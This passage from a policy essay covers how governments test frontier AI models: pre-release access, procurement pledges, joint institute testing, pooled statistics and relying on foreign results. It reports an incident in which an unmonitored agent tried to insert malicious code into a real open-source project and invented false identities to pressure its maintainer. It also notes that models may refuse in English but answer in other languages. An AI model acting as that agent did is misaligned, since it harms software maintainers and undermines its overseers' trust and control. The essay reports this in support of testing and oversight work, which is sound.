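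Testing after release comes too late to prevent some harms, and an ordinary account limits what testers can learn. A developer's terms of use may also forbid attempts to break the model's safeguards. Parliament could pass a law protecting official testers from being sued for such attempts, but the developer could still close their accounts.

As a customer, the government can also promise that no ministry, hospital or tax office will buy a model unless an evaluator has tested it and published the result. This is easier to keep than a promise about the whole market, since officials control their own purchases and refusing a model doesn't affect private users. The promise's force depends on how much the government spends and whether it has an acceptable alternative to the models it refuses. Open models sometimes provide one. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate July's attack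 on its systems after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

Finally, a government can promise to act on test results at home. It could require hospitals and electricity companies to fix a serious software flaw within a set number of days after an evaluator reports that a new model can exploit it. Foreign developers can't veto such a promise, but it would do little against a model that helps people make a biological weapon, because the available defences are slower and less reliable.

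A country that cannot compel developers to cooperate would be unwise to promise that its own institute will test every frontier model before release, because it could not keep that promise if a developer refused. Australia's proposed duty to permit independent assessment will face the same problem if a large foreign developer would rather leave than comply.

### Testing together

Several institutes have formed an international network and run joint tests, which can save money because a dozen countries don't each need to build the same cyber range. Joint testing also lets institutes share knowledge that one of them may lack. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Korean or Swahili, and testers who speak those languages are more likely to notice. The network's exercises on languages and AI agents were well suited to sharing this kind of knowledge.

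Institutes can pool their attempts to make a finding that a model fails a task more convincing. If one institute runs 60 attempts without a success, the model's true success rate could still be as high as about 5%. If five institutes each run 60 attempts without a success, that limit could fall to about 1%. This works only if they all use the same task, model version and settings. If each institute adapts the test to local conditions, they learn more about how results vary but less about the overall rate.

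If all the institutes use the same test, they share its faults. Suppose each of three institutes has a 30% chance of missing a danger. The chance that all three miss it is about 3% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if they design their tests independently, but it stays at 30% if they run identical tests and the fault is in the design. AISI's free Inspect software makes cooperation much easier, but the partners should write some of their own tasks.

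Joint testing doesn't solve the access problem by itself. A partnership can test public models freely, but it needs the developer's agreement, and perhaps the host government's, to test an unreleased one. In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, because both governments wanted the tests and both developers cooperated. The American block on sharing models with AISI in 2026 showed how quickly such an arrangement can fail.

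Another reason to share the work is that testing can be dangerous. Wählisch describes a July incident in which AISI gave agents internet access and did not actively monitor them. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented false identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI found and disclosed the incident itself and set out to change its practices. If an experienced institute can make this mistake, a dozen new ones running the same tests separately would create more chances to repeat it. It may be safer to run the riskiest tests in a few well-contained facilities and let visiting experts take part.

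### Relying on another country's results

A country can also accept the results of tests done by someone else. Medicines regulators do this when they base an approval on a trusted foreign regulator's assessment. For AI, this would spare developers repeated tests and let a country with few specialists benefit from the work of a larger team.

A country that relies on another's tests may not be given the findings. Pralle and colleagues write that until Germany builds its own capacity, its ability to anticipate frontier risks will depend heavily on what foreign institutes are willing to share. The NSA's benchmark is classified, and the White House has refused to publish its review framework. Even a close ally might receive a reassuring summary with no way to check it. Wählisch points out that developers can also cite a government test in their own reports without disclosing what the testers found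 or how they responded.

The country that does the testing may also have different interests. Its testers may have to promote their own industry, as CAISI does, and may care less about another country's languages, electricity grid or elections. The Boeing 737 MAX shows this risk in aviation, where countries routinely rely on the safety certificate of the country that built the aircraft. After two crashes killed 346 people, China and many other countries grounded the plane in March 2019 before the American regulator did. European officials then insisted on reviewing the design themselves before they let it fly again.

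A country can rely on foreign test results more safely if it sets conditions in advance. It could accept a test only if the foreign institute disclosed which version it tested, what access it had, which tasks it used and what it found. If any of this were kept secret, the developer would have to let the country's own institute test the model before selling it there. The country would also need to repeat a few of the foreign tests each year, as the technicians in Gujarat did with the auditors' readings, and have enough specialists of its own to do so.
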